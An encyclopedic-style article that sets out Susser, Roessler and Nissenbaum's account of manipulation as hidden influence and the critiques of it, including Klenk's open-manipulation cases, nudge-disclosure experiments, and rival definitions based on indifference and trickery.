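# Critiques of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account of manipulation as hidden influence

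## What Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum mean by hidden influence

Manipulation is a way of getting other people to think, feel or act as one wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, philosophers often characterise it as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. That leaves open whether all such influence is manipulation or only some of it. In two 2019 papers, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defended the hidden-influence account, which holds that a manipulator steers someone's decision without that person realising it. Philosophers who think that people often manipulate one another openly have since objected to this account.

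Susser trained as a philosopher and teaches information science at Cornell University. Roessler, who writes on autonomy and privacy, was a professor of philosophy at the University of Amsterdam until she retired in 2025. Nissenbaum, of Cornell Tech, is known for her theory of privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. The three worried that companies and political campaigns could steer people with the data they collect about them, and they took their test cases from Facebook, Uber and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. They set out their account at length in *Online Manipulation* (2019), a law journal article. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) is a shorter version for policymakers and refers readers to the longer paper for the full defence.

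### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudges

Susser and colleagues write that there are two ways to influence a decision. One can change the options open to the target (the person making the decision) or change how the target understands those options. They illustrate both with the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work later hours.

She might argue that shoppers stay out late on long summer evenings, so late shifts would bring in more commissions. Or she might offer overtime pay, which changes the staff's options but which they can consider and turn down. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum count both as persuasion, by which they mean rational persuasion, or changing someone's mind by openly giving reasons that the person can evaluate. In everyday English "persuade" also covers the offer one can't refuse, but they set that broader sense aside because it lumps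 acceptable influence together with unacceptable influence.

If neither approach works, the manager could threaten to fire people or hold a gun to their heads. This is coercion, which leaves the target only one acceptable option. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum draw here on Joel Rudinow's idea of "irresistible incentives", which a person could refuse only through heroism, madness or something equally unusual, and on Allen Wood's idea of a lack of acceptable alternatives. What is acceptable depends partly on circumstances, since the threat of dismissal matters less to someone with another job to go to.

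On this view, coercion still works through the target's own decision-making. People have to understand a threat in order to give in to it, and they can explain afterwards why they did. A few refuse, like the Germans who would not give up their Jewish neighbours under threat of death. Persuasion and coercion are close to moral opposites, but in both cases the target knows what is going on, whereas the target of manipulation does not.

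Deceiving someone means causing them to hold false beliefs. Suppose the manager has no authority to fire anyone, or her gun is a convincing fake. Her team knows that she is trying to influence them and what she wants, but they are wrong about how she is doing it. Susser and colleagues class this as manipulation, so an influence can be hidden in their sense even when its target knows who is exerting it and why. They hold that nearly all deception is manipulation but that a good deal of manipulation involves no falsehood. A manipulator can frame true information misleadingly, or dwell on an unimportant fact so that the target gives it too much weight. Manipulators also don't have to work on beliefs. During a disagreement, someone might casually mention an unrelated matter that their partner still feels guilty about, to wear down the partner's resolve.

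Of the kinds of influence related to manipulation, nudges are the hardest to separate from it. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term for any feature of the setting in which people choose (the "choice architecture") that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding options or much altering economic incentives. Their best-known example is a cafeteria that puts the healthier food at eye level. For Susser and colleagues, a nudge is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits some weakness in the way people make decisions. A nutrition label meets neither condition. They are more suspicious of a message Minnesota used to get more residents to pay their taxes, which truthfully told them that 90% already did. Depending on how the state conveyed this, its purpose may have been hidden. The two papers are not easy to reconcile on the cafeteria. In the shorter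 one, Susser and colleagues call it "plausibly manipulative", because it works outside people's awareness and makes use of a bias. In the longer one, they judge most of the nudges that Thaler and Sunstein recommend to be transparent and not manipulative. They don't judge the cafeteria separately there, but use it to explain choice architecture and as an example of a nudge that treats everybody alike.

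### The definition and its conditions

The longer paper defines manipulation as imposing "a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". Susser and colleagues explain that the manipulator influences the target's beliefs, desires, emotions, habits or behaviour either without the target's conscious awareness or in a way that would keep the target from becoming aware of the influence "by undermining usually reliable assumptions".

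The clause about assumptions answers a difficulty that Sunstein had raised. Nobody knows everything that bears on their choices, so it is unclear what exactly an influencer must disclose for an influence not to be hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think that a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets need not also explain the psychology that makes them effective. People get by on rough assumptions, and smokers correctly assume that health officials want them to stop and are using information, fear and disgust to get them to. But suppose the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers. The influence would then be hidden, because the packets would look the same and smokers would reasonably but wrongly make the same assumption.

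The shorter paper counts an influence as covert if the target is not consciously aware of it *and* could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision, where the longer paper has "or". An influence that people overlook but would spot as soon as they looked can therefore be manipulation under the longer paper's wording but not under the shorter paper's. The shorter paper also includes the targeting and exploiting of vulnerabilities in its definition of manipulation, whereas the longer one treats them separately. Since Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum point to the longer paper as the fuller statement, its version is the better one to hold them to.

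In that version, hiddenness is, strictly speaking, the only necessary condition. Exploiting vulnerabilities is how manipulators hide an influence. Some vulnerabilities are common to nearly everyone, such as giving too much weight to evidence that comes to mind easily. Others come from belonging to a disadvantaged group or from a person's own history and habits. Targeting, or fitting the influence to a particular person's vulnerabilities, makes manipulation more effective and more worrying, but a hidden influence is still manipulative if it isn't aimed at anyone in particular. Making hiddenness the only necessary condition is slightly at odds with the test for nudges, which requires both hiddenness and exploitation.

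"Only necessary condition" also understates what Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require, because they build two further requirements into the idea. One is intent. They argue that an influence that stays hidden by accident is not manipulation, since everyone expects some of the causes of their experience to lie outside their awareness. But people do not expect, and should not have to expect, somebody to be secretly meddling, as if they lived on the set of *The Truman Show*.

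Manipulation is also what philosophers call a success concept, one that applies only when the attempt works. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum compare lying with deceiving. Whether someone lied depends only on what the speaker did, but deceiving requires that somebody end up with a false belief. Similarly, hidden influence counts as manipulation only if it affects the target's decision-making. Individual cases are therefore very hard to prove, since an investigator would need to know both what the influencer intended and what went on in the target's mind.

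For that reason most of the longer paper is about manipulative practices, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. An investigator identifies such a practice by looking at whether the influencer tried to conceal the strategy, whether it was meant to exploit weaknesses, and how closely it was targeted. The strategy need not have worked on anyone in particular. Regulators can therefore use the account even though they can rarely establish what moved a given customer or voter. Under this definition, a firm can engage in manipulative practices without having manipulated anybody in the strict sense.

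### The two martini cases

Susser and colleagues offer two stories about drinking to support their claim that hiddenness is the defining feature of manipulation. They use the stories to argue against Robert Noggle's earlier theory, according to which manipulators push people's beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals.

In one story, you love martinis but ought not to drink. Your friends know this, but they would feel like lushes drinking without you, so they keep putting the finest martinis in front of you until you have one. They have made you want something you had good reason not to want. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum nevertheless say that your friends have not manipulated you. If you could not resist, they coerced you. If you could have resisted and didn't, you were persuaded by bad reasons. If you struggled and lost, the struggle shows that the choice was yours. A perfect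 martini on the next table would have tempted you in much the same way.

In the other story, different friends know that you worry about gaining weight. They hear that you plan to spend the evening drinking, which you agree you shouldn't do. So they post articles on Facebook and Twitter about the calories in alcohol and the link between drinking and weight gain, knowing that you will probably see them. You do see them, and you decide not to drink. Nobody has told you anything false, and you have done what you think you ought to do. But Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum say your friends have manipulated you, because they influenced your decision-making without your noticing and directed it to their own ends. If you later found out why they had posted the articles, you would feel manipulated.

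Together, the stories are meant to show that making someone choose worse is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. They also show where Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum disagree with Wood, whose work they otherwise draw on a good deal. Wood thinks that manipulators get around or subvert the target's *rational* decision-making. Susser and colleagues think that people can act irrationally under someone's influence without being manipulated, as the tempted drinker does, and can reason perfectly well while being manipulated, as the reader of the articles does. For them, manipulation depends on whether the influence goes through the target's conscious decision-making.

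The two groups of friends differ in more than secrecy, since one tempts and the other informs. A closer test would keep the articles and drop the secrecy. Suppose the second group had sent you the same links with a note saying they hoped you would skip the martinis tonight. Hardly anyone would call that manipulation, so the secrecy seems to make the difference in that story. Whether there can be manipulation *without* secrecy is a separate question, and there Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum depend on their verdict about the open temptation. The part of that verdict about coercion looks weak, because a drinker who cannot resist a martini still has a perfectly acceptable alternative, which is to decline it. Rudinow's phrase about irresistible incentives may fit such a person, but Wood's about missing alternatives does not, although Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum treat the two as different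 ways of making the same point.

### Authorship and autonomy

Susser and colleagues base these verdicts on an argument about what makes a decision somebody's own. They concede that nobody decides free of outside influence and, following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, say that an autonomous person is *part* author of his or her life. On their account, a choice is mine because I treat my own reasons for acting as decisive.

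An influence I know about still leaves the decision to me. Once I see that my friends want me to drink, I can weigh that against other things, discount it or guard against it, and I can mention it later when I explain what I did. I can do none of this with an influence I don't know about. I believe I am making up my own mind while someone else is steering my decision, and to that extent they have replaced me as the decider. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum admit that the replacement is rarely complete. They add as support that someone who gave in to coercion feels used, whereas someone who finds out they were manipulated feels played, like a puppet.

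The account depends heavily on the step from knowing about an influence to being able to treat it as one consideration among others. Awareness gives the target a chance to do that but may not give them the strength, which is why critics cite open guilt trips.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum then turn from authorship to autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices, using a standard distinction between two conditions. The competency condition requires the mental, emotional and social abilities to think a choice through, form an intention and act on it. The authenticity condition requires that people could, on reflection, endorse their values and reasons as their own. Neither condition is meant to be demanding. Emotions and convictions count as part of deliberation, and people need not examine every step. It is enough that, if they stopped to think, they could roughly explain why they acted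 and endorse those reasons. In the three authors' view, hidden influence damages both competency and authenticity. Targets deliberate less competently because they don't know that someone has arranged their choices to steer them, and they cannot authentically endorse what they cannot see. Susser (2019) makes the second point in *Invisible Influence*, arguing that such influence gets people to act for reasons they don't understand and therefore can't endorse.

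The calorie story doesn't quite fit this. The drinker does care about gaining weight and could endorse that as a reason to stay sober, but couldn't correctly explain why calories were on their mind that evening. People rarely know where their thoughts come from, so this gap can't by itself amount to a loss of authorship. The case has to depend on the requirement of intent, because the problem is that somebody planned the thought and concealed the plan.

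Susser and colleagues accept that some of the alleged victims might have made the same choice anyway, but they hold that these people could still have been manipulated, because manipulation interferes with the process of deciding, whatever the outcome. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment, even though a decorator might do it better, because he wants the result to reflect his own taste. In the shorter paper they add the case of a person who has fought a bad habit all their life and one day finds it gone. That person would be glad, but might also be deeply confused and suspicious about the cause. On their account, even a manipulator who gets people to eat better and exercise more harms them by making them opaque to themselves.

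The reply is consistent with calling manipulation a success concept only if success means affecting someone's decision-making rather than changing their decision. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum say that it does, but not how large the effect must be. They also don't claim that manipulation is always wrong. In their view, it always carries a harm, but a greater good can outweigh that harm, for instance when manipulation is the only way to save someone's life.

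### Goodin and Ware

The political theorist Robert Goodin had already tied manipulation to secrecy in *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), where he defined it as power exercised deceptively and against the "putative will", or presumed will, of the people subject to it. Susser and colleagues keep the secrecy but call the influence "hidden" rather than "deceptive", to distinguish manipulation from deception, and they drop the requirement about the will. They have to drop it because in the calorie story the drinker already agreed that an evening of drinking was a bad idea, so the friends did not act against the drinker's will in any obvious sense. Goodin also left playing on psychological weaknesses out of his definition, according to Robert Wechsler's review of the book, City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, whereas Susser and colleagues think manipulators work mainly by exploiting such weaknesses.

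The political scientist Alan Ware came closer to their view in *The Concept of Manipulation* (1981). He held that one person manipulates another only if the second does not know or does not understand how the first is affecting his choices. He also separated the process from its results, as they did later. He thought we may approve of what manipulation brings about, and even think it justified, without approving of how it was done. He then considered a case that sounds like open manipulation. A parent says of a small child, "I knew what little B was trying to get me to do", gives in anyway, and adds that the child really knows how to manipulate both his parents. Ware replied that a parent who understood what the cunning child was up to may have given in to a kind of blackmail, but not to manipulation, and that calling it manipulation is only a way of excusing oneself.

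## Whether manipulation can happen in the open

Several philosophers would disagree with Ware about little B's parents. They think that someone can see exactly what another person is doing, give in, and still be manipulated, and they argue for this mainly with examples. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Michael Klenk (2021) uses three such cases from other writers and two of his own to argue against what he calls the covertness thesis, the claim that an influence must be hidden to count as manipulation.

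### Five cases of open influence

Anne Barnhill gives the example of a guilt trip. Janice has booked a holiday in New York City, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend together, he keeps telling her things like "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" He knows this will make her feel very guilty, and he thinks she should. She cancels. Barnhill points out that a guilt trip can be completely obvious. Klenk adds that Janice may know exactly why her father is being so dramatic and would probably cancel anyway, especially if he means what he says.

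Some readers may doubt that Mike harms his daughter, so Klenk turns to Moti Gorin's story of two employees competing for one promotion. One of them is a recovering alcoholic, and her rival wants her to relapse. He makes no secret of this as he drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk. After a stressful event, she starts drinking again. She begins missing work, and he gets the promotion.

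Krstić and Saville give a more complicated case, set in the Second World War. American soldiers will fight only if it is common knowledge that none of them will defect, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Japanese propagandists announce that they will treat Black defectors well. The Black soldiers know this is false and that the announcement is a trick to spread distrust, and the Japanese expect them to know. But the white soldiers may not know that the Black soldiers know. Even if none of the white soldiers is racist, they will think that some of their comrades are. Trust breaks down, and the Americans withdraw their Black units and lose strength.

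Klenk says that the Japanese deceived nobody here and that the Americans were aware of the appeal to racism. But of the five examples, this is the least convincing case of open influence. In the version he quotes, only the Black soldiers clearly recognise the trick, while the propaganda works on the others. If instead every soldier recognises the trick but can't be sure that the rest do, withdrawing the units would be a sensible response to a real loss of trust, and Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could say that the Japanese had openly changed the Americans' situation.

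Klenk's own two cases are about the internet. Zaire is an expert on targeted advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She hasn't planned to have children, knows why she is seeing the adverts and tries to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt her decision. Marianne, a moderate Republican, believes that Twitter's algorithm shows her whatever stirs her emotions and her loyalty to her own side. She knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her, but she still ends up resenting the media and the left more than before.

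A defender of the covertness thesis might reply that Zaire and Marianne know about the influence in general but don't notice it working on them at the time. Klenk considers a similar reply for Zaire and thinks it won't work for Marianne, though her resentment seems as much a matter of feeling as Zaire's doubts. Susser and colleagues can't easily use the reply in either case, because they said of graphic warnings on cigarette packets that an influence isn't hidden if people can work out roughly why it is there and how it works. Zaire and Marianne know much more than that.

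Klenk also cites Allen Wood, who finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that advertisers can manipulate people without deceiving them. Klenk argues that if the covertness thesis were true, Wood would have misunderstood what manipulation is, and that this is hard to believe. But Wood was writing about manipulation without deception, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum agree is common. Klenk avoids this problem by using "deception" broadly enough to include misleading people about one's aims or methods. Nothing in the words he quotes suggests that Wood meant it so broadly.

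### Coercion or bad reasons

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum had already considered Barnhill's and Gorin's cases in 2019, along with Noggle's example of Satan tempting Christ during his fast. They treat all three like the case of friends who openly tempt a martini lover. Either the target cannot resist, which is coercion, or the target can resist but doesn't, and has "simply been moved by bad reasons". Either way, the decision still belongs to the target. Klenk mentions the coercion reply only in passing and calls it implausible without saying why, but Susser and colleagues' own paper contains reasons to doubt it.

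Like the martini drinker, the recovering alcoholic still has an acceptable option, which is to refuse. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum say in a footnote that a person's own beliefs and feelings do not determine what is acceptable, so the strength of her craving doesn't change this. They also say that people under coercion recognise giving in as the only acceptable option, whereas she presumably thinks that drinking is about the worst thing she could do. Janice also had an acceptable option, since she could still have gone to New York. Her father did not take the trip away from her or threaten her with anything except her parents' worry.

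Suppose instead that the alcoholic could have resisted. In the martini case, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe someone in her position as "persuaded by bad reasons". But persuasion in their sense involves trying to show people that going along would serve their own ends, whereas the rival wants his colleague to wreck hers, and he keeps pressing her until he catches her at a weak moment. This is neither coercion nor persuasion as they define them, and because he does it openly, they can't call it manipulation.

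The reply also assumes that resistance is all or nothing, but someone might turn down a drink nineteen times and accept it the twentieth time. Since Susser and colleagues accept that authorship comes in degrees, it is hard to see why only hidden influence could reduce how far someone is the author of a decision.

They could answer more simply that open pressure is a separate kind of influence, often wrong for reasons of its own, and that people who call it manipulation are using the word loosely. Later in the same paper, they mention "overt guilt trips or transparent forms of pressure" as influences that they don't consider manipulative, and there they don't call them coercion or persuasion. But many people do call such tactics manipulation. Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which he revised in March 2026, lists guilt trips, peer pressure, nagging and emotional blackmail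 among the tactics commonly called manipulation. He is a rival theorist, but his list agrees with ordinary usage. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum need a good reason to leave these tactics out of the definition, and the one they offer is that awareness leaves people in control of the decision.

### Experiments on disclosed nudges

Whether knowing about an influence gives people this kind of control is partly an empirical question. Klenk and a co-author had made a related point in an early response to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019), where they argued that it takes empirical testing to show that manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. The most relevant experiments are about nudges. Many people don't notice a nudge unless someone points it out, according to the review article *Nudgeability*, and researchers often assumed that nudges work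 only "in the dark". The philosopher Luc Bovens predicted in 2009 that people would correct for a default once they knew about it. (A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing.)

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, tested whether defaults influence people who have been told about them. They used advance directives, the documents in which people say what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. Participants filled in a hypothetical directive with some answers already ticked. For one group the ticked answers favoured comfort, and for the other they favoured prolonging life as much as possible, even if that meant more pain. Half the participants learned about the defaults before they started, and the rest learned after completing the form and could then revise it. The defaults affected people's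 choices despite the disclosure.

The default influenced participants even though they knew about it and had no reason to give it any weight. Hagmann (2014), one of the experimenters, explained in a talk on the study that the disclosure told participants they could be in either group, so the ticked answers gave them no information about which treatment was better and no reason to treat the default as expert advice. The decision was hypothetical, though, and people without firm views may be content to leave a box as it is.

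Other researchers have found much the same thing. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 effect sizes from 23 publications and found that, overall, transparency made nudges more effective at changing behaviour and made no difference to other outcomes. Most of this evidence is narrow, because 88% of the effects came from default nudges and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) also found that people complied more with digital defaults when they received a disclosure up front.

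*Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away* (2019) describes a field experiment in which researchers tried to get customers to buy healthier food, partly by rearranging the products. Fruit sold about as well in the week when a message explained the purpose of the nudge as in the week without it. But the message said only that the aim was to help customers make healthy choices, and didn't mention that anyone had moved the products.

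Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed the experiments and challenged on methodological grounds the general conclusion that greater transparency leaves the effects of nudges unchanged.

These results do not refute the hidden-influence account as a definition. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum can say that nobody manipulated the people who knew about a default and kept it, and perhaps some participants thought about the default and were happy with it. But the results do weaken the argument for the definition. If people routinely weighed the influences they knew about like any other consideration, a ticked box should have had much less effect once they knew the tick was arbitrary. Unticking a box is also probably easier than resisting guilt or a craving, so these experiments give little reason to expect that knowing about stronger pressures would protect people from them.

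### When the target sees through the ploy

Klenk has another objection, which doesn't depend on how we judge guilt trips. He argues that the covertness thesis implies what he calls the covertness counterfactual: if the target had uncovered the hidden influence, it would not have been manipulation. For example, a car salesman might try to sell a more expensive model by appealing to a buyer's pride and asking what her colleagues would think if they saw her in it. On this view, if she realises what he is doing, he hasn't manipulated her. Klenk thinks this is wrong for three reasons.

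His conceptual objection is that whether an action is manipulative should depend on what the manipulator does, but if manipulation must be hidden, it depends on whether the target notices. If the target uncovered the scheme by chance, the action would no longer count as manipulation.

Klenk's moral objection is that if targets can prevent manipulation by uncovering it, they plausibly have an obligation to do so, and those who fail would share responsibility for what happened to them. He regards this conclusion as clearly wrong.

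He also fears that the covertness thesis will push policymakers towards educating the public when they should be dealing with the people who manipulate. Governments could respond to hidden influence by making companies hide less or by making the public more alert, and educating the public is often politically easier than regulating companies.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum seem not to have answered Klenk in print, but their longer 2019 paper already contains much of an answer. It requires the manipulator to *intend* the influence to be hidden, whereas Klenk, who relies mainly on the shorter paper, says their view leaves open whether someone could manipulate by accident. They also compare manipulating with deceiving. If I see through your lie, you haven't deceived me, even if I saw through it by luck. Hardly anyone thinks this makes deception depend too much on the person lied to, or that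 people who believe liars are morally at fault. Klenk would need to explain why manipulation is different.

The policy complaint fails for another reason. A regulator looking for manipulative practices would ask whether the car dealership was *trying* to hide its influence, and could act even if that buyer wasn't fooled.

Klenk considers a weaker thesis, that manipulation is *attempted* hidden influence, and admits that it would avoid the conceptual and moral problems. He says that his opponents can't adopt it because they insist on success. They do insist on success for what they call manipulation, but their account of manipulative practices is close to the weaker thesis. Klenk also likes the idea of separating manipulative behaviour from its effect on the target, but says that it can't save the covertness thesis because that thesis is about manipulative behaviour. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum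 make roughly the same separation.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum don't distinguish quite cleanly between trying to conceal an influence and succeeding. If a salesman tries to conceal his influence so clumsily that no reasonable person would expect the concealment to work, his conduct meets their test of attempted concealment but not their definition of a manipulative practice. That seems easy to repair, so the covertness counterfactual is less of a problem for their account than the open cases are. Gorin's rival isn't trying to conceal anything, so judging him by his strategy instead of his success makes no difference.

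### What has to be hidden

Cass Sunstein accepts that manipulation is usually hidden but thinks "hiddenness" is too hard to specify to serve as the defining feature. His question about cigarette warnings was meant to show this difficulty. He defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" the target's capacity for reflection and deliberation.

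Susser and colleagues reply that the word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition creates its own problem, because how much engagement is enough is a question about values. Sunstein thinks hidden manipulation might be justified to stop a kidnapping. But if influencing the kidnapper this way is justified, Susser and colleagues argue, then it seems to have engaged the kidnapper's deliberation as much as it needed to, so by Sunstein's definition it wasn't manipulation. This objection works only if "sufficient" means "enough to make the influence acceptable all things considered", and Sunstein could mean something narrower.

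Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's answer about reliable assumptions also has a problem, because it makes whether an influence is hidden depend on what people generally know. If most users learned how targeted advertising works, the same adverts could stop being manipulative without any change in what the advertisers did or how well the adverts worked.

Another way to keep some secrecy in the definition is to say that manipulators hide their intentions, even when their influence is obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry discusses two versions of this view. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. For Gregory Whitfield, a manipulator tries to get people to want or do something other than what he thinks they want, using methods that obscure his intentions and make them deniable. Both versions fit Shakespeare's Iago well, since he poses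 as Othello's friend while planning to destroy him. Othello knows that Iago is influencing him but does not know why.

Noggle objects that a teenager who nags for a new phone obviously intends to get it, and that teenagers who press a friend to smoke plainly want the friend to smoke. Whitfield's condition is easier to meet, since it requires only that manipulators could plausibly deny their intentions. But Noggle doubts that nagging and peer pressure work, or count as manipulation, only when such a denial would be plausible. Gorin's case poses a greater problem for both versions, because the rival openly admits what he wants.

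Noggle has his own theory of manipulation, but he says the covert view explains well why manipulation seems hostile to reason and why people think it undermines autonomy. He also admits that theories that treat manipulation as trickery, including his own earlier one, have trouble explaining nagging and peer pressure.

### The demarcation dilemma

Dropping the requirement that manipulation be hidden creates a problem that Klenk calls the demarcation dilemma. Manipulators control their targets to some degree, and coercion also takes control away from people. If the target knows about the influence and goes along with it willingly, it is unclear what was wrong with it. If she knows about it and goes along unwillingly, she isn't acting in the strict sense, and the influence looks like coercion. Neither case seems to leave room for manipulation. The covertness thesis avoids this problem because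 the target cooperates willingly but doesn't know what is going on. Klenk rejects the thesis but considers this the most significant point in its favour.

The dilemma is much like the choice between coercion and bad reasons, and has similar weaknesses. People under coercion do act, as Klenk concedes in a footnote and Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum insist. People can also be wronged when they act willingly. The alcoholic may want the drink very much when she takes it, but her rival has still treated her appallingly.

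Klenk responds by defining manipulation as careless influence and allows that coercion may be one form of it, with force added. But Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition of coercion is enough to separate manipulation from coercion, without appeal to hiddenness or carelessness. Mike leaves Janice free to go to New York, so by that definition he does not coerce her.

Mike is harder to distinguish from a parent who mentions once, and sincerely, that she will worry. Both influence their child openly, appeal to the child's feelings, and leave the child able to take the trip. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum can say that neither is manipulating the child. Philosophers who think Mike is manipulating his child have to explain the difference by something other than secrecy.

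## Rival definitions: carelessness, trickery, mistakes and pressure

Klenk's own definition makes no mention of secrecy. It turns on why the manipulator chose one way of influencing the target over another.

### Careless influence

According to Klenk, someone acts manipulatively if and only if

- they aim to get the target to do, think or feel something through some method, and
- they disregard whether that method reveals to the target any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

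He writes that a typical manipulator wants the target to do something and picks a method they would have picked even if it had not shown the target any reasons. The manipulator needn't be aware that they would have picked it anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example of Kate Manne's that supports this point. Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks pay her too little attention. She seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend to.

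On Klenk's account, manipulators may care a good deal about whether the target *has* reasons. Parents usually believe that their small children have good reason to do as they are told, but small children don't grasp reasons well, so parents often choose whatever method is most likely to work. Officials who nudge people for their own good may do the same. Klenk counts both as manipulators because they don't choose their methods in order to show anybody a reason.

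This lets Klenk distinguish Mike from a parent who mentions once that she will worry. The worry gives Janice some reason to stay at home, and one sincere remark is enough to make her aware of it. By Sunday evening Mike is telling her nothing new, and he presumably carries on because it works. But Mike also thinks Janice *ought* to feel guilty, so he may believe he is making her face a reason she would rather ignore. Klenk says all five of his open cases fit his definition, but he doesn't go through them.

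The definition covers only what the manipulator does, so the car salesman acts manipulatively whether or not the buyer sees through him. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, adds a separate account of the target's side, on which the target's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. Iago wrongs Othello by not caring whether he shows him any real reasons, and that wrong helps explain why Othello kills his wife, Desdemona. Othello could complain about this even if Desdemona had been unfaithful, since the complaint is about how he came to believe that she was.

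### The Headspace test

Klenk suggests testing whether an influence is careless by asking what the influencer would have done if the influence had not revealed any reasons to the person influenced. His example is the meditation app Headspace, which sends users notifications called "Mindful Moments". He asks whether the designers would have chosen these messages if the messages had not shown users any reasons for being mindful.

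In the published article, Klenk says that the messages are manipulative if the answer is "no", for instance because the designers only wanted people to use the app more. This is almost certainly a slip, since by his own definition the answer should be "yes". Designers who cared only about use would have sent the messages anyway, whereas designers who wanted to show people their reasons would have looked for something else.

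A case from Moti Gorin shows a remaining problem with the corrected test. A politician wins over voters with rational arguments, but only because she thinks arguments are the most effective way to get elected. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, uses this case to show that manipulators can give people very good reasons. But if only good arguments would have moved her voters, she would not have used arguments that gave them no reasons, because she would have lost. She would therefore answer "no", just as an honest politician would. To distinguish them, the test has to ask whether she would have been just as willing to use an equally effective method that revealed no reasons to voters, since she would have been and an honest politician would not.

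In the same essay Klenk explains why he no longer calls the view "careless influence". "Careless" made people think of someone lazy or sloppy, while the typical manipulator plans with great care. He now calls it the indifference view, because manipulators are indifferent specifically to whether their method reveals reasons. In the 2022 chapter he had called it negligence and compared manipulation to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, whereas a liar intends to communicate something false.

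The newer definition also replaces "disregards". Under it, an influence is manipulative if it aims at a goal and the purpose of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of means. Klenk reads "aims" in terms of function, so a design can be manipulative even if nobody intended its effect.

### Is the definition too broad?

Klenk accepts that his definition makes much buying and selling manipulative, since sellers don't usually set out to reveal their customers' reasons. He replies that manipulation is a morally neutral concept, so calling something manipulation leaves open whether it is wrong. He suspects that it often isn't, as when parents manipulate young children.

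A neutral definition of manipulation may suit some purposes. Noggle observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that some evolutionary psychologists use "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for influence. But he says that in ordinary conversation people use the word partly to criticise. With a neutral definition, we would also still need to work out which manipulation is wrong and why.

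Neutrality also weakens Klenk's argument against the covertness thesis. He rejects that thesis largely because guilt trips and open temptation seem plainly manipulative. But hardly anyone would call it manipulative for a job applicant to wear a suit to an interview. The indifference view would, because the applicant wants to make an impression and one day's clothes reveal little about what someone is like to work with. If our judgements about cases can refute the covertness thesis, they also count against the indifference view. Klenk could reply that wearing the suit is harmless manipulation, but then Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum may also ask us to revise our judgement about guilt trips.

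The breadth does little to solve the demarcation dilemma, because Klenk distinguishes coercion by force and reduced agency, not by indifference. Indifference does more to separate manipulation from rational persuasion, because it explains how the two can differ even when they use the same words.

### Trickery

Noggle's theories concern the state the manipulator tries to bring about in the target. In 1996 he argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulating people means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Someone's attention falls short if they dwell on what matters less to their choice.

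This is the best-known version of the trickery account, which treats deception as only one kind of manipulation and so can cover some open appeals to emotion. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion. He sees nothing deceptive in its appeal to fear, though people often cite it as a model of political manipulation. The 1996 theory can also count it as manipulation if Lyndon Johnson's campaign was trying to make voters more afraid of Barry Goldwater than it thought they should be.

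That proviso matters because the ideals in the 1996 theory are the manipulator's own. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, notes that this makes manipulation look similar to lying, which could explain why it is wrong. Liars say what they believe to be false, and Noggle's manipulators try to instil attitudes that they consider faulty. But Mike thinks Janice should feel extreme guilt, so by his standards he is correcting her emotions, and on the 1996 theory he isn't manipulating her. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, ask whether the attitude is objectively faulty, and they can say that Mike is manipulating Janice if her guilt is out of proportion.

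Anne Barnhill, who devised the example of Mike and Janice, amended Noggle's definition in two ways. The manipulator must influence the target's attitudes directly, and the target must fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically against her self-interest, or probably against it in the circumstances.

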